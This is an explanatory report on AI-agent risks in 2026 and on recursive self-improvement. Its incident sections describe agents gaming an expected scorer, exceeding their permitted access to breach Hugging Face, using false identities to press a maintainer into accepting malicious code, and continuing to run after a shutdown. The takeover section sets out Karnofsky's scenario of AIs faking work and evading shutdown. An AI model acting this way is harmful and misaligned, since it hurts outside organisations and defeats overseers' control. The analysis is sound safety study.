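How often an agent shared a post depended on both the number of accounts it saw share the post and the total number of accounts it saw. An agent that saw 2 of 10 accounts share a post shared it at most 1% of the time. When it saw 20 of 100 do so, the same proportion, it shared the post between 20% and 94% of the time, depending on the content. Predictions that used only the proportion were often wrong, while those that used both numbers closely matched the full simulations, including how many agents had to share a post at the start for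 it to reach most of the network.

This is encouraging for developers, because they can measure an agent's responses far more thoroughly than anyone could measure a person's. But these agents used one small model, remembered nothing and made a single yes-or-no decision. An agent with a memory, dozens of tools and a long task could face far too many situations for researchers to test each one 200 times, and they would have to know in advance which details affect its choices.

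Developers also can't rely on what agents say about themselves. *Do LLM Agents Compromise Like Humans?* (2026) studied agents that made decisions in pairs. The agents moved towards their partners' choices about as much as people do, but showed little of the mutual adjustment that occurs between people. The responsibility they reported had little connection with how much they compromised. Someone who looked only at the results, or only at the agents' reports, would have misunderstood how the pairs worked.

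### Do people need to understand what they rely on?

People depend on many things they don't fully understand. Doctors have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s without a complete explanation of how they work. Employers trust staff without understanding how their brains work, and nobody can explain every price in a market. In each case, people rely on experience, testing and limits on the damage, and the same approach could work for AI.

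People learn less from testing and observing a system when it changes quickly or responds to being tested. A company may replace an AI model before learning much about its rare faults. Claude Sonnet 4.5 apparently behaved better because it recognised that it was being tested, which an anaesthetic in a clinical trial can't do. Markets are weaker evidence than they seem that people can manage systems they don't fully understand, since the Flash Crash showed how badly traders and regulators could misjudge one.

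Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope made a stronger objection in their 2023 essay "AI is easy to control", arguing that developers have far more access to an AI than anyone has to a human mind. Developers can examine all of its internal numbers, change them, and train it directly towards the behaviour they want. They can also copy it and run it again from the same starting point with one detail changed, to see what difference that makes.

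Research from 2026 supports much of this argument. The "spider" experiment depended on changing one pattern while leaving everything else alone, and the social network predictions depended on asking the same question hundreds of times. But access to the numbers doesn't guarantee that anyone can explain them, as the Jacobian lens's limits show, and a company that only rents a model may not have this access. An accident is also harder to reproduce the more it involves the outside world, because a developer can restart an agent from a saved copy but can't return the customers who read its emails, or the websites that changed while it worked, to their earlier state.

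How much people need to understand also depends on what they are trying to do.

| Task | What people need to know |
|---|---|
| Stop a system | When to stop it, and that stopping is safe |
| Accept a piece of work | How to recognise a good result |
| Repair a fault | What caused it, and what else the repair will change |
| Allow an action that nobody can undo | What the system will do, including in unfamiliar conditions |

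Knight Capital's staff could have prevented most of the company's loss with only the knowledge in the first row. The last row requires much more, and neither interpretability nor group testing can yet provide it for complicated agents. Until they can, companies can avoid needing some of that knowledge by limiting what agents can reach. For example, an agent working on a copy of a database can't delete the original, even if it does something nobody expected.

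## What have real incidents with AI agents shown?

In several incidents during 2026, AI agents got past the limits on what they could reach and entered computer systems that nobody had asked them to touch. The largest was a July attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. About 700 of OpenAI's agents took part, and OpenAI needed nine days to find out that its agents were responsible.

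The number of agents clearly mattered in that attack, because the agents shared their findings and ran experiments that no single agent could have run. Speed mattered less, since OpenAI's staff had seen warning signs for weeks. In the other cases, one slow agent with the same access could probably have done much the same. Most of the agents were taking tests, many with safety filters switched off, so these incidents are a poor guide to how often agents misbehave in ordinary use.

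### A test with impossible tasks

On 7 July OpenAI resumed ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each task gives an agent a program with a known security flaw, which the agent has to use to retrieve a "flag", a piece of secret data that proves it got in. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some of which ran for days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff members investigated with a researcher from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. OpenAI had meant each agent to work alone, without internet access.

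About 95% of the agents in the attack were copies of an internal research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block hacking to measure what the models could do.

Many of the tasks were probably impossible, since OpenAI found that no model had ever solved 198 of the 898. Those 198 made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. On 8 July an agent stuck on an impossible task discovered that it could leave notes for other agents in an internal service they shared. Three hours after its first message, 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July about 1,200 agents, a small share of those OpenAI had launched, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

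It took the agents less than four hours to find a way to work out the flag for any task, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026), a short summary by one of the investigators. They could have submitted the flag and received full marks. But they had read a research paper about ExploitGym and inferred from it that a scorer would examine how they had obtained the flag. Although OpenAI ran no such check, the agents spent the next few days trying to deceive the scorer they expected, and this work led to the attack on Hugging Face.

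The agents also divided the labour. One agent sent about a tenth of all the assignments on the message board while it was active, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work traceable to it. Some experiments required an agent to risk failing its own task so that the others could learn from the result. Agents recruiting for these experiments looked for volunteers with little time left, and sometimes pressured them.

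### The attack and how it ended

On 10 July an agent found login credentials that some Hugging Face users had left exposed on the internet, and posted them for the other agents. Early the next morning it got a Hugging Face server to reveal private information. The share of active agents taking part then rose from about 20% to more than 90%. That afternoon another agent ran its own commands on a server, and in less than 13 hours the agents had administrator-level access to several groups of machines.

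By the time the attack ended, the agents had run code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers, downloaded four private collections of code and copied some private data. OpenAI reports no effect on its own customers' data or products.

OpenAI describes the agents as cheats looking for the answers to their tasks. METR concluded that most of them were looking for information about the scorer. It used AI to classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined in the busiest period. Of these, 97 had shown interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, so at least 86 had shown interest in both. METR did not have time to check these classifications in detail.

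At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, including all 11 that METR identified as the main coordinators. METR thinks something outside the agents shut them down, but doesn't know what. OpenAI can't have done it in response to the attack, because it didn't yet know about the attack. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

### The agents that refused

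METR describes one agent that declined to take part at all, reasoning that another agent's uploads to Hugging Face were malicious and that it should avoid them. A second agent gained the ability to restart or delete running servers but chose not to use it, although it kept using stolen credentials. A third considered emailing a real researcher to ask for access to a dataset, and asked the other agents for their consent. One objected that this would be social engineering (manipulating people into giving access), and no one sent the email.

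These were exceptions. Many agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack went beyond their task, then joined it. METR searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their job, and others saw no way to do it, though they didn't look for one.

One agent's refusal makes little difference when hundreds of other copies carry on, though it would have fully protected an employer who had only that agent. Shen and colleagues similarly saw agents in their simulated firms work around other agents that objected.

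### Why OpenAI took so long to notice

The agents began leaving messages before July. According to OpenAI, an agent first left a note asking others for a missing file on 12 May, during a training run. Later that month, an internal team saw an agent using a message board and saw agents reaching the internet without permission.

On 27 June a security tool raised an alert. The staff who responded traced it to agents that were being tested on ExploitGym and were using an internal service as a message board, but advised that the test didn't need to be stopped. The agents had gained administrator access to that service the day before. By 4 July their activity was so heavy that the service broke down. OpenAI then found evidence of the intrusion, took the service offline and rebuilt it. OpenAI restarted the tests on 7 July, and the agents had a new message board by the next day.

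OpenAI says that the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents had not understood the importance of the messages or even known that the board existed. Some of their own staff had identified the board more than a week earlier, but that information had not reached the leaders.

Hugging Face announced on 16 July that someone had attacked it. OpenAI contacted it the next day as a customer, to ask whether any of OpenAI's data was affected. OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored outside the company only after a separate alert on 19 July. On 20 July, they connected the agents to the attack, 69 days after the first note and 23 days after the first alert.

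Repairing the damage took longer than stopping the test. On 20 July staff disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages and removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. On 23 July OpenAI reported that it had shut down everything using that family of research models, but on 29 July it found another version still running. Switching off one set of agents also did not remove what they had left behind. On 19 July, copies of a different model came across keys from the earlier intrusion and used them to regain administrator access.

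OpenAI has since extended its automatic monitoring of agents' written reasoning. It says the new system would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI had already studied this attack, so its claim doesn't show how well the system would detect a different one. The staff who decided on 27 June to let the test continue had already received an alert.

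### Would one slow agent have done the same?

A single agent might have been able to break into Hugging Face, given enough time. According to METR, one agent found both the credentials and the first way to extract data, and a single agent ran the first commands on the servers. OpenAI attributes the main chain of the intrusion to one agent built on its research model.

But scale made it much more likely that some agent would get that far. If each agent has a one-in-10,000 chance of discovering how to contact the others, a company that runs one agent will almost certainly never see it happen. If the company runs 20,000, the chance that at least one succeeds is 86%, and the others then only have to find the first agent's note. Similarly, every agent on the board could use the Hugging Face credentials as soon as one had found them.

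METR also thinks the group reached several goals that even a long-running agent of similar ability probably could not have reached alone. For example, the agents tried to find out what happened after one of them submitted its work. An agent stops running once it submits, so it can't observe this itself, but it can arrange for a message to reach the others. METR is less sure how much the cooperation helped overall. The agents duplicated work, overwrote one another's files and pursued mistaken theories, and METR did not see them find a general way to fool the scorer.

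OpenAI found that some training runs had rewarded the research model for solutions it reached by getting around obstacles in unintended ways. This behaviour became more common as training went on. Every copy of the model therefore started with a similar tendency, which may help explain why more than 90% of the 533 agents that METR counted as active during the attack joined it.

Speed had little to do with the missed warnings, because OpenAI had weeks to act on them. It may have mattered more on 11 and 12 July, when the agents took 13 hours to get from their first command to their widest access. At a tenth of the speed, that would have taken more than five days. Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July, so it might have stopped a slower attack partway if it had noticed it just as soon.

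Complexity also contributed. The incident could happen only because impossible tasks, persistent agents, a shared service with unknown flaws and a false belief about the scorer were all present. None of these looked very dangerous by itself, a pattern that Perrow's theory of normal accidents describes.

The investigators then had trouble understanding what had happened. They spent six days at OpenAI with the 1,300 transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens. Even at one million tokens each, a person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need more than 30 years to read them. METR therefore gave most of the reading to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. The copies made mistakes that the investigators didn't catch for some time, and they often adopted the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case a copy summarised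 an agent's malicious and misleadingly labelled change to some code without making clear that the change was deceptive. METR did not catch the copies lying, but says it might not have noticed if they had lied.

### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident in late July in which scale played almost no part. AISI ran a hacking exercise 122 times with seven models, according to its *Incident Report*. The agents were supposed to break into a simulated network, but in 10 runs they also acted against real people and organisations, 19 times in all.

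GPT-5.6 Sol took two of the 19 actions, both in a single run. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took the other 17, in nine of the 43 runs in which AISI used it, or about one in five. But most of the actions were part of one long effort by one agent, which tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created false identities to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. The agents also made simpler mistakes. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that Mythos 5 mistook two unconnected software developers for legitimate targets because of coincidental matches in its searches.

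The activity began on 25 July. On the morning of 28 July AISI's security staff received an alert about unusual data leaving a test machine, and within an hour they had ended every run and isolated the machines involved. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm, though it says that several attempts nearly succeeded and that people's caution stopped them.

One slow agent could have done nearly all of this. An agent using a false identity has to persuade a person, who replies at human speed, and someone typing by hand could have done the same work in three days. The only sign of cooperation was that one agent left public messages offering to work with others and explaining how to reuse its accounts. Later agents found the accounts and used them.

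AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the filters against hacking. It had not told them to leave real people alone, because it had assumed that well-trained models wouldn't need the instruction. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to conclude it could solve the exercise only by going outside it. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, since agents behaved the same way in some runs with correct instructions.

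### Cases that took months to come to light

On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had breached three real organisations during tests dating back to April. The models were Claude Opus 4.7, Mythos 5 and one used only internally. Anadolu Agency reported that a malicious software package made by Mythos 5 had run on 15 systems, and that the tests had been set up wrongly. This kind of error gives a slow agent the same opportunity as a fast one.

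In June, agents entered an online portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and OpenAI discovered this in August. At least a month passed before anyone noticed, so the agents' speed can't explain the delay, and a single slow agent would also have had time to enter the portal.

The table compares these cases with the Hugging Face attack and the agents' first intrusion into OpenAI's own systems. A dash marks a missing figure.

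| Case | Agents | Duration | Time until discovery | Harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal service | — | 26 June to 5 July | 1 day to the first alert, 9 days until OpenAI recognised an intrusion | Service broke down and had to be rebuilt |
| Hugging Face | About 700 | 11 to 13 July | About 2 days until Hugging Face cut off access, 9 days until OpenAI made the connection | Code run on 41 servers, private code and data copied |
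| AISI's exercise | 10 runs out of 122 | 25 to 28 July | Up to 3 days | None found |
| Anthropic's tests | — | From April | 3 to 4 months until disclosure | Three organisations breached, malicious package run on 15 systems |
| Medicare portal | — | June | 1 to 3 months | Unauthorised entry |

The cases with the most agents were not the ones that took longest to discover. Having many agents may even have helped people notice, because the agents on OpenAI's message board were active enough to break the service they were using, which a single quiet agent would not have done.

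### Weakened control or badly run tests?

People who see the incidents as early evidence that developers are losing control can point to OpenAI's own report, which calls the Hugging Face attack the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking someone without authorisation. Nobody told the agents to do it, and many recognised that it was outside their task. Several separate protections failed, at a company with more money and expertise than almost any other that uses agents. AISI, which has no product to sell, says the behaviour in its own exercise was new and more severe than it had expected.

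Others see ordinary failures of security and management. IANS's *OpenAI's Postmortem Recasts the Hugging Face Breach as an Incident Response Failure* (2026) points to gaps in OpenAI's monitoring and governance. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's account of the attack, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had been fairly cautious while exploring what it could do.

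OpenAI also argues that its commercial products are much safer than the agents in the test. In its preliminary experiments, agents were over a hundred times less likely to break into systems outside their task when they ran with the instructions and software that customers get. This is strong evidence that the test conditions mattered, though OpenAI was judging its own products. The result is less reassuring when very large numbers of agents are running, because even rare misbehaviour then happens often.

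Hugging Face announced the attack four days before OpenAI linked it to its own agents. That sequence is hard to reconcile with the suspicion of some commentators, reported by the law firm Pinsent Masons, that the attack was a publicity stunt to show off the models' power.

Ordinary failures explain well how the incidents began. OpenAI could probably have prevented the attack on Hugging Face by stopping the test on 27 June, and AISI could have restricted internet access. But the properties of AI also made a difference. An impossible task would only have wasted time if one agent had been working on it, but with tens of thousands of persistent agents and a shared service, it led to a break-in at another company.

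The incidents give much weaker support to the idea that people can't regain control. Hugging Face shut the agents out, AISI ended its runs within an hour of the alert, and OpenAI stopped both the test and the training of the research model. In each case, people could stop the agents once they understood what was happening. OpenAI had a working off switch but didn't know it should use it, which is the same difficulty as in Wiener's example of the patient.

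### The cases nobody has found

The public knows only about incidents that someone discovered and disclosed. Hugging Face happened to notice the attack, and OpenAI traced its own part through an alert about something else. The Medicare case stayed hidden for at least a month. An agent that copied a few files and left no trace would probably not appear in any report, so the true number of incidents is likely higher than the known number.

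However, the known cases come largely from conditions that encourage this behaviour. Developers and AISI gave agents hacking tasks, some of them impossible, and switched off filters that would have blocked many of the actions. They also record what their agents do and have staff who examine the records, so incidents are easier to find there than in a small business whose agent has done something similar.

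Rates are even harder to estimate than totals. AISI reports how many runs it made with the two models that misbehaved, but one exercise is weak evidence about other tasks. OpenAI removed from METR's report some details of how many agents it had run, so outsiders can't calculate what share joined the message board.

The companies also influence what investigators can examine. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) notes that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July. That excluded the messages in May and the intrusion into OpenAI's systems on 19 July. The investigation also didn't cover how well OpenAI's safeguards worked or how the behaviour arose in training, so the explanation based on rewards comes from OpenAI alone.

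OpenAI could remove non-public information from METR's report, but METR says that, except where noted, nothing important to its conclusions is missing. METR's only payment was about $400,000 in free use of OpenAI's models. It admits that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting investigators affected some drafting and editing decisions, but it stands by its findings.

A reader commenting on the LessWrong version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* called the investigation's terms extremely restrictive and wanted investigators to have the kind of access and editorial independence that the NTSB, the US transport accident agency, has after a plane crash. METR has called for independent investigations that trace misbehaviour to particular training runs and check whether a developer's remedies would work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent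 root cause investigations* reports that a full investigation of this kind could take weeks or months. METR's investigators had six days at OpenAI. AISI is checking its past tests for similar behaviour that it may have missed.

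## Could human-level AIs overpower people or soon surpass them?

In the incidents of 2026, people regained control once they understood what was happening. Regaining control could become harder if AI systems were far more numerous or capable. Karnofsky argues that human-level AIs could defeat humanity if they were about as numerous as people. But he assumes they would all turn against people together, and there is little evidence that they would.

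A better-supported worry is that AI would not stay at human level for long, because companies would use it to build better AI. By November 2026, Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast as before, and outside investigators attributed most of the speedup to AI. It is still unclear whether progress will keep accelerating or level off.

### What Karnofsky assumes and what he argues

Karnofsky uses "defeat" to mean that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. The argument in his Cold Takes essay has five parts, which he supports in different ways.

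| Claim | Karnofsky's support for it |
|---|---|
| Each AI can do the intellectual work of a skilled person | Assumed |
| Several hundred million copies can run at once | Calculated from the cost of training |
| The AIs share an aim hostile to people | Assumed |
| They coordinate to pursue it | Assumed, with email as one possible means |
| They can find computers that nobody will switch off | Argued, with examples |

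In his main scenario, people do most of the work of making AI powerful, because it is profitable. The company that builds the first human-level AI puts copies of it to work in well-paid jobs such as programming and trading, and spends the earnings on more hardware. Some copies find ways to use the hardware more efficiently, so more can run. Other companies put AI in charge of business decisions, robots and perhaps weapons. Meanwhile, the AIs mostly behave well, since an early revolt would fail. They also secure an "AI headquarters", a property where they can run servers and factories safely, and build up money, allies and military equipment until they can win.

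Karnofsky doesn't think a cautious world with few AIs would be safe either. A single AI could break into some servers, copy itself and recruit a few people to rent more computers. The company renting out the computers might mistake the operation for an ordinary investment business.

Karnofsky concludes that anyone who accepts that such an attack could succeed should already be worried, before hearing any account of why AIs would attack. That seems premature. Several hundred million people are left-handed, and they could do enormous damage if they all conspired, but nobody worries about this because they have no common aim. Copies of one AI model are more worrying because they have the same parameters and might share a harmful tendency. But the danger then depends on how likely that tendency is, and Karnofsky postpones that question.

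Nintil's 2022 essay *Set Sail For Fail?* challenges his numbers, using the example of GPT-3, which was supposedly trained on 1,024 chips. Those chips could do enough arithmetic to run about 125,000 copies of the model. But each copy takes up 350 gigabytes of memory and each chip has 32, so together the chips could hold only about 90 copies.

Memory reduces the number of copies, but by much less than the GPT-3 example suggests. In practice, many copies share one loaded set of parameters, and in Dean's example a single chip serves 440 copies.

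Nintil also argues that the number of AIs hardly matters, because one system with enough speed, memory and planning ability could be dangerous by itself. The system it describes thinks 100 times as fast as a person and plans better than people do, so the argument is not quite about human-level AI.

### Could AIs do this without bodies?

Karnofsky replies that AIs could pay or persuade people to act for them, operate robots remotely and make money online. He compares them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who want to bring down our civilisation and can reach us only through the internet. He thinks we would be right to fear them.

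The comparison shows that AIs' lack of bodies doesn't fully protect people, but it doesn't show how fast such a population could gain power. An invention earns little until someone has built, tested and sold it. A new medicine needs clinical trials and official approval, and a new machine needs parts, a factory and several rounds of redesign. Competitors may also lobby against the company that owns the invention. Hundreds of millions of AI researchers could therefore produce a huge number of designs in a year and still have few products to sell.

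The writer Kevin Kelly uses the term "thinkism" for the belief that progress needs only more thinking. He argues that no amount of thought can replace the experiments needed to cure cancer. Nintil accepts this but points out that cyberattacks need no laboratory. An AI could extort money online, invent a human identity, and use it to lease equipment and hire staff. This would be slower than scenarios in which AI invents miraculous weapons, and it might go unnoticed.

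The evidence from 2026 partly supports both views. OpenAI's agents broke into another company's servers without physical help. But in the AISI exercise, an agent used false identities to pressure a software maintainer to accept malicious code, and the maintainer refused. A takeover would need a great many people to agree to such requests, and some of those who refused would probably report them.

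### Would the AIs act together?

If many companies and governments have AI, their systems might keep one another in check. Karnofsky considers this a reasonable answer to many frightening stories about technology, but he says it fails here because rival AIs provide no balance if they all side with one another against people. His reply assumes that the AIs would cooperate, so it can't persuade someone who doubts that they would.

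*Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), by the engineer K. Eric Drexler, makes a detailed case for such doubts. Drexler argued that people mostly want AI to provide services, such as translating a document or designing a part, and that each service is a limited task that needs only a limited budget and amount of time. A large collection of these services could do everything a general-purpose AI could, including research on better AI, without forming a single agent with plans of its own. People could also make it difficult for AI systems to conspire by giving them different training, information and roles.

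Companies have since moved some way from this design. They sell general-purpose models and run them as agents that work for hours or days, often with thousands of copies of the same model. OpenAI had told its agents to work alone, but about 700 of them cooperated in the attack on Hugging Face. They were trying to satisfy a scorer, though, and showed no sign of wanting to overthrow anyone. Models from different companies often make the same mistakes, but this doesn't mean they share goals. So there is good evidence that copies can cooperate without permission, but much weaker evidence that AIs from rival developers would unite against people.

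The United States and China might each see the other's monopoly on the first human-level AI as a threat to its survival. They would probably spy on each other, restrict chip exports, and perhaps attack data centres before the system was finished. Whichever country built it first might have only a year or two before the other caught up, and would have reasons to use its AI for weapons, surveillance and mining before using it for long-term research.

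This makes a quiet takeover by one company's AIs less likely, but it could create other dangers. Governments might build fortified data centres with their own power supplies, which would be ideal bases for hostile AIs. The country in second place would also be under pressure to skip safety work.

### Would people notice and switch them off?

Karnofsky expects some warning signs before a takeover. He compares the situation to a revolution, in which people who have seemed peaceful start fighting as soon as they think enough others will join them. In his scenario, AIs occasionally cause trouble, but the world doesn't stop using AI because of it.

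That part of his scenario resembles 2026. After the hacking incidents, Amodei called for AI companies to slow down together. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him, while Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and President Donald Trump disagreed, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. Still, OpenAI extended its monitoring and AISI re-examined old tests in response to the incidents. People learn from each failed attempt, which makes perfect secrecy harder to maintain for long.

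Karnofsky thinks a large population of AIs would find a way around the most obvious defence, switching off the servers, though he agrees that it would make a takeover harder. The AIs could get human allies to rent property in their own names. They could fake evidence that they were doing their jobs while using a company's servers for something else. Or they could deter attacks on a site by protecting it with drones or making a deal with a government.

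Parts of this are plausible on a small scale. OpenAI's agents created their own administrator accounts, and one version of the research models kept running after OpenAI thought it had shut them all down. But hiding a large population would require a lot of hardware. The estimate that Anthropic could run about 2.7 million copies implies that a million copies would need about 220,000 H100 chips. At 700 watts each, the chips alone would use about 150 megawatts, enough for a small city. More efficient software would lower that figure, and AIs could spread across many data centres, whose owners would have to work out which customers were genuine. Hiding a few copies seems much easier than hiding a population comparable to humanity.

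### How AI research could feed on itself

Even if AIs never turned against people, they might soon become much more capable than the people overseeing them. Chan and colleagues describe a feedback loop in which AI systems do more of the research that produces the next systems, which then do even more of it. Other technologies also help improve themselves, as when engineers use computer chips to design new ones, but AI would differ in how much of the work it took over.

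They concentrate on software because a developer can put an improved model to work almost immediately, while new chip factories take years to build. Their model of software progress is:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ

A is the quality of the software and E is the amount of research labour. λ measures how much adding labour speeds up progress, and β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find. Once AI does all the research, E grows in proportion to A. If software becomes twice as efficient, for example, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers.

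The result then depends on r = λ/β, the "returns to research effort", which is roughly the number of times software quality doubles when research labour doubles. If r is above 1, each doubling of the AI workforce more than doubles software quality, and progress accelerates. If r is below 1, progress slows.

In a 2025 analysis, Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill give central estimates of r between 1.2 and 1.9 for three areas of AI research. Averaging across the three areas gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so r is about 1.4. Chan and colleagues start from an estimate that better software currently halves the computing power needed to train a model of given ability every 4.5 months. Starting from that pace and using the average λ and β, each doubling of efficiency would take 76% as long as the one before. After nine doublings, or about 17 months, progress would be more than ten times as fast as today.

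The next table applies the same formula to other values of r, with β set to 1.

| r | Length of the second doubling | Time for nine doublings | Pace at the end, compared with today |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 5.2 months | 6.3 years | 0.3 times |
| 1.0 | 4.5 months | 3.4 years | The same |
| 1.2 | 3.9 months | 2.1 years | 3.5 times |
| 1.4 (the averages above) | 3.4 months | 1.4 years | 11 times |
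| 1.9 | 2.4 months | 10 months | About 270 times |

The forecast changes greatly within the range of the estimates of r, and the estimates themselves are very uncertain. Their 90% intervals run from about 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7, and 1.1 to 3.2, so the data don't rule out an r below 1 in two of the three areas. In the last row, the ninth doubling would take less than a day, which suggests that the formula stops being realistic well before then.

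The estimates may also be biased. The growth in computing power that makes λ hard to interpret could make r look too high. But most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, which would make r look too low. Ho and Whitfill measured research labour by counting the people who published papers, which could bias the result either way.

*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) puts the chance of an accelerating software loop at roughly even. The paper explains that such a loop could slow down and stop if each generation of AI researchers improves the next by less. The first might double the performance of the second, for example, which might then improve the third only 1.5 times. Even a strong loop must end at physical limits, but those may be far away. By one rough measure, language models need 100,000 times as much computation as a person to learn, which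 leaves room for about 17 doublings in efficiency before they match people.

### What could slow the loop down?

The value of r already accounts for diminishing returns, including researchers' tendency to repeat one another's work. Chan and colleagues discuss four other possible obstacles.

Researchers need computing power to test their ideas. If experiments must grow in proportion to the largest training runs, the limited data suggest that better software alone can't cause an intelligence explosion. It might if small experiments reliably show what will work at large scale. There is some historical evidence for both possibilities. Developers already predict some results of large training runs from very small ones. But the transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings much larger gains when developers use a lot of computing power, so small experiments can understate its benefits.

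Human-written text on the internet is growing too slowly to support even the current pace of progress beyond 2028. For mathematics and programming, developers have partly solved this problem by letting models attempt tasks and learn from whether they succeed. Results can be checked quickly in these fields and in much AI research, but often not in biology, because cells take as long to respond to an AI's experiment as to a person's.

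As AI speeds up some tasks, the tasks it can't do may take up most of the remaining time, an effect known as Amdahl's law. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, expect this to produce "growth spurts". If AI could improve only one of two necessary steps in training, progress would be rapid for a while and then stall until AI could improve the other. Theoretical work suggests that sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could overcome such bottlenecks, but nobody knows which tasks will be hardest to automate.

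Training runs can also take three months or more. With an r of about 1.4, the third doubling would take only 2.6 months, so from then on developers would have to make much of their progress without training a new model from scratch. They could repeatedly improve an existing model, or use the efficiency gains to shorten the runs, but it is unclear how far either method can go.

### Is the loop strong enough yet?

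Cunningham and colleagues, a group of economists and AI researchers, estimate how close AI is to a "self-sustaining acceleration". By this they mean that progress would keep speeding up even if companies stopped adding people and computing power. The condition is:

return to research × gain in research from better AI × gain in AI from better software > 1

They measure AI ability on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many tests into one score. The calculation works like this:

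1. Software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year, so the return to research is about 1.
2. Tripling software efficiency adds about 7 points to a model's score.
3. For the loop to sustain itself, those 7 points must triple research effort, because the next tripling of efficiency will require it. This takes a gain of about 15% per point, compounded continuously.
4. Since the launch of coding agents, engineers' reports suggest a gain of only about 9% per point. Seven points then multiply research effort by about 1.9, well short of 3.

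On these figures, the loop has about 60% of the strength it needs. Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation very rough and note that the gain per point has been rising. The estimate also leaves out a second, slower loop through money. Better AI brings in revenue and investment, which companies use to buy more chips, and those chips help them build better AI. This could relieve the shortage of computing power.

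They add that AI might improve quickly only at the kinds of work that improve AI. A model could become extremely good at making training more efficient, where software can measure success, while improving slowly at medicine or running a company. People would then have more time to adapt than the pace of AI research suggests. But software can also check the results of programming and hacking, so even this narrow acceleration could make AI harder to contain.

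### Anthropic's doubled pace

Companies have reported several signs that AI is speeding up their research. Chan and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that AI wrote more than 80% of its approved code in May 2026, compared with a few percent in January 2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did between 2021 and 2025. But more code doesn't necessarily mean better models. Anthropic says that AI can't yet design and build its successor unaided, and may never do so.

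METR has since measured progress more directly, spending 11 weeks studying confidential research, interviewing Anthropic's staff and examining test results from unreleased models. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR found that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The Indian Express gives the 95% interval as 1.5 to 2.8, and METR's broader range for the speed-up is 1.3 to 3.

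METR's best guess is that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration. Taken literally, this means that progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* adds that hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR doesn't think they explain why it lasted. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds its own successors.)

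The 80% figure is much harder to check than the 1.9 figure. Anthropic removed most of the reasoning behind it from the public report, including most of the evidence that METR found most convincing. METR acknowledges that readers therefore have to rely on its judgment more than it would like.

Anthropic has promised stronger security and monitoring once its progress is twice as fast as the best sustained pace before AI contributed much, if AI is plausibly the reason. In August 2026, the company said it didn't believe its models had reached this point. By early November, in a filing for its planned sale of shares, it said it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) concludes from METR's report that Anthropic has already met it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the investigation.

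People were still directing the research. METR found that most of the acceleration came from researchers using AI as an assistant, and that AI could not yet contribute very significantly to the most important stages of training by itself. Staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice the gain they had reported with Mythos 5 a few months earlier. These figures come from informal polls and interviews, and people may misjudge their own productivity.

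Staff feel 12 times as productive, but progress is twice as fast, partly because the newest model has been in use for only a short time. Linch (2026), in *AI is already massively speeding up AI research*, adds that AI directly speeds up research work, but progress also depends on chips and data, and good ideas become harder to find. To double overall progress, AI would therefore have to make research work much more than twice as fast. This makes AI's contribution more impressive, but it also means that these obstacles are already limiting progress.

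When METR plots Anthropic's test scores over time, the line becomes about twice as steep around October 2025. This change could come from a single large boost from coding agents, after which the slope would stay constant, or from the start of an intelligence explosion, in which the line would keep getting steeper. METR reports that AI's contribution has been growing and that it found no convincing evidence of a major bottleneck over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That extrapolation assumes the line will keep getting steeper, and one year of data is weak evidence for that.

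### Less time to correct mistakes

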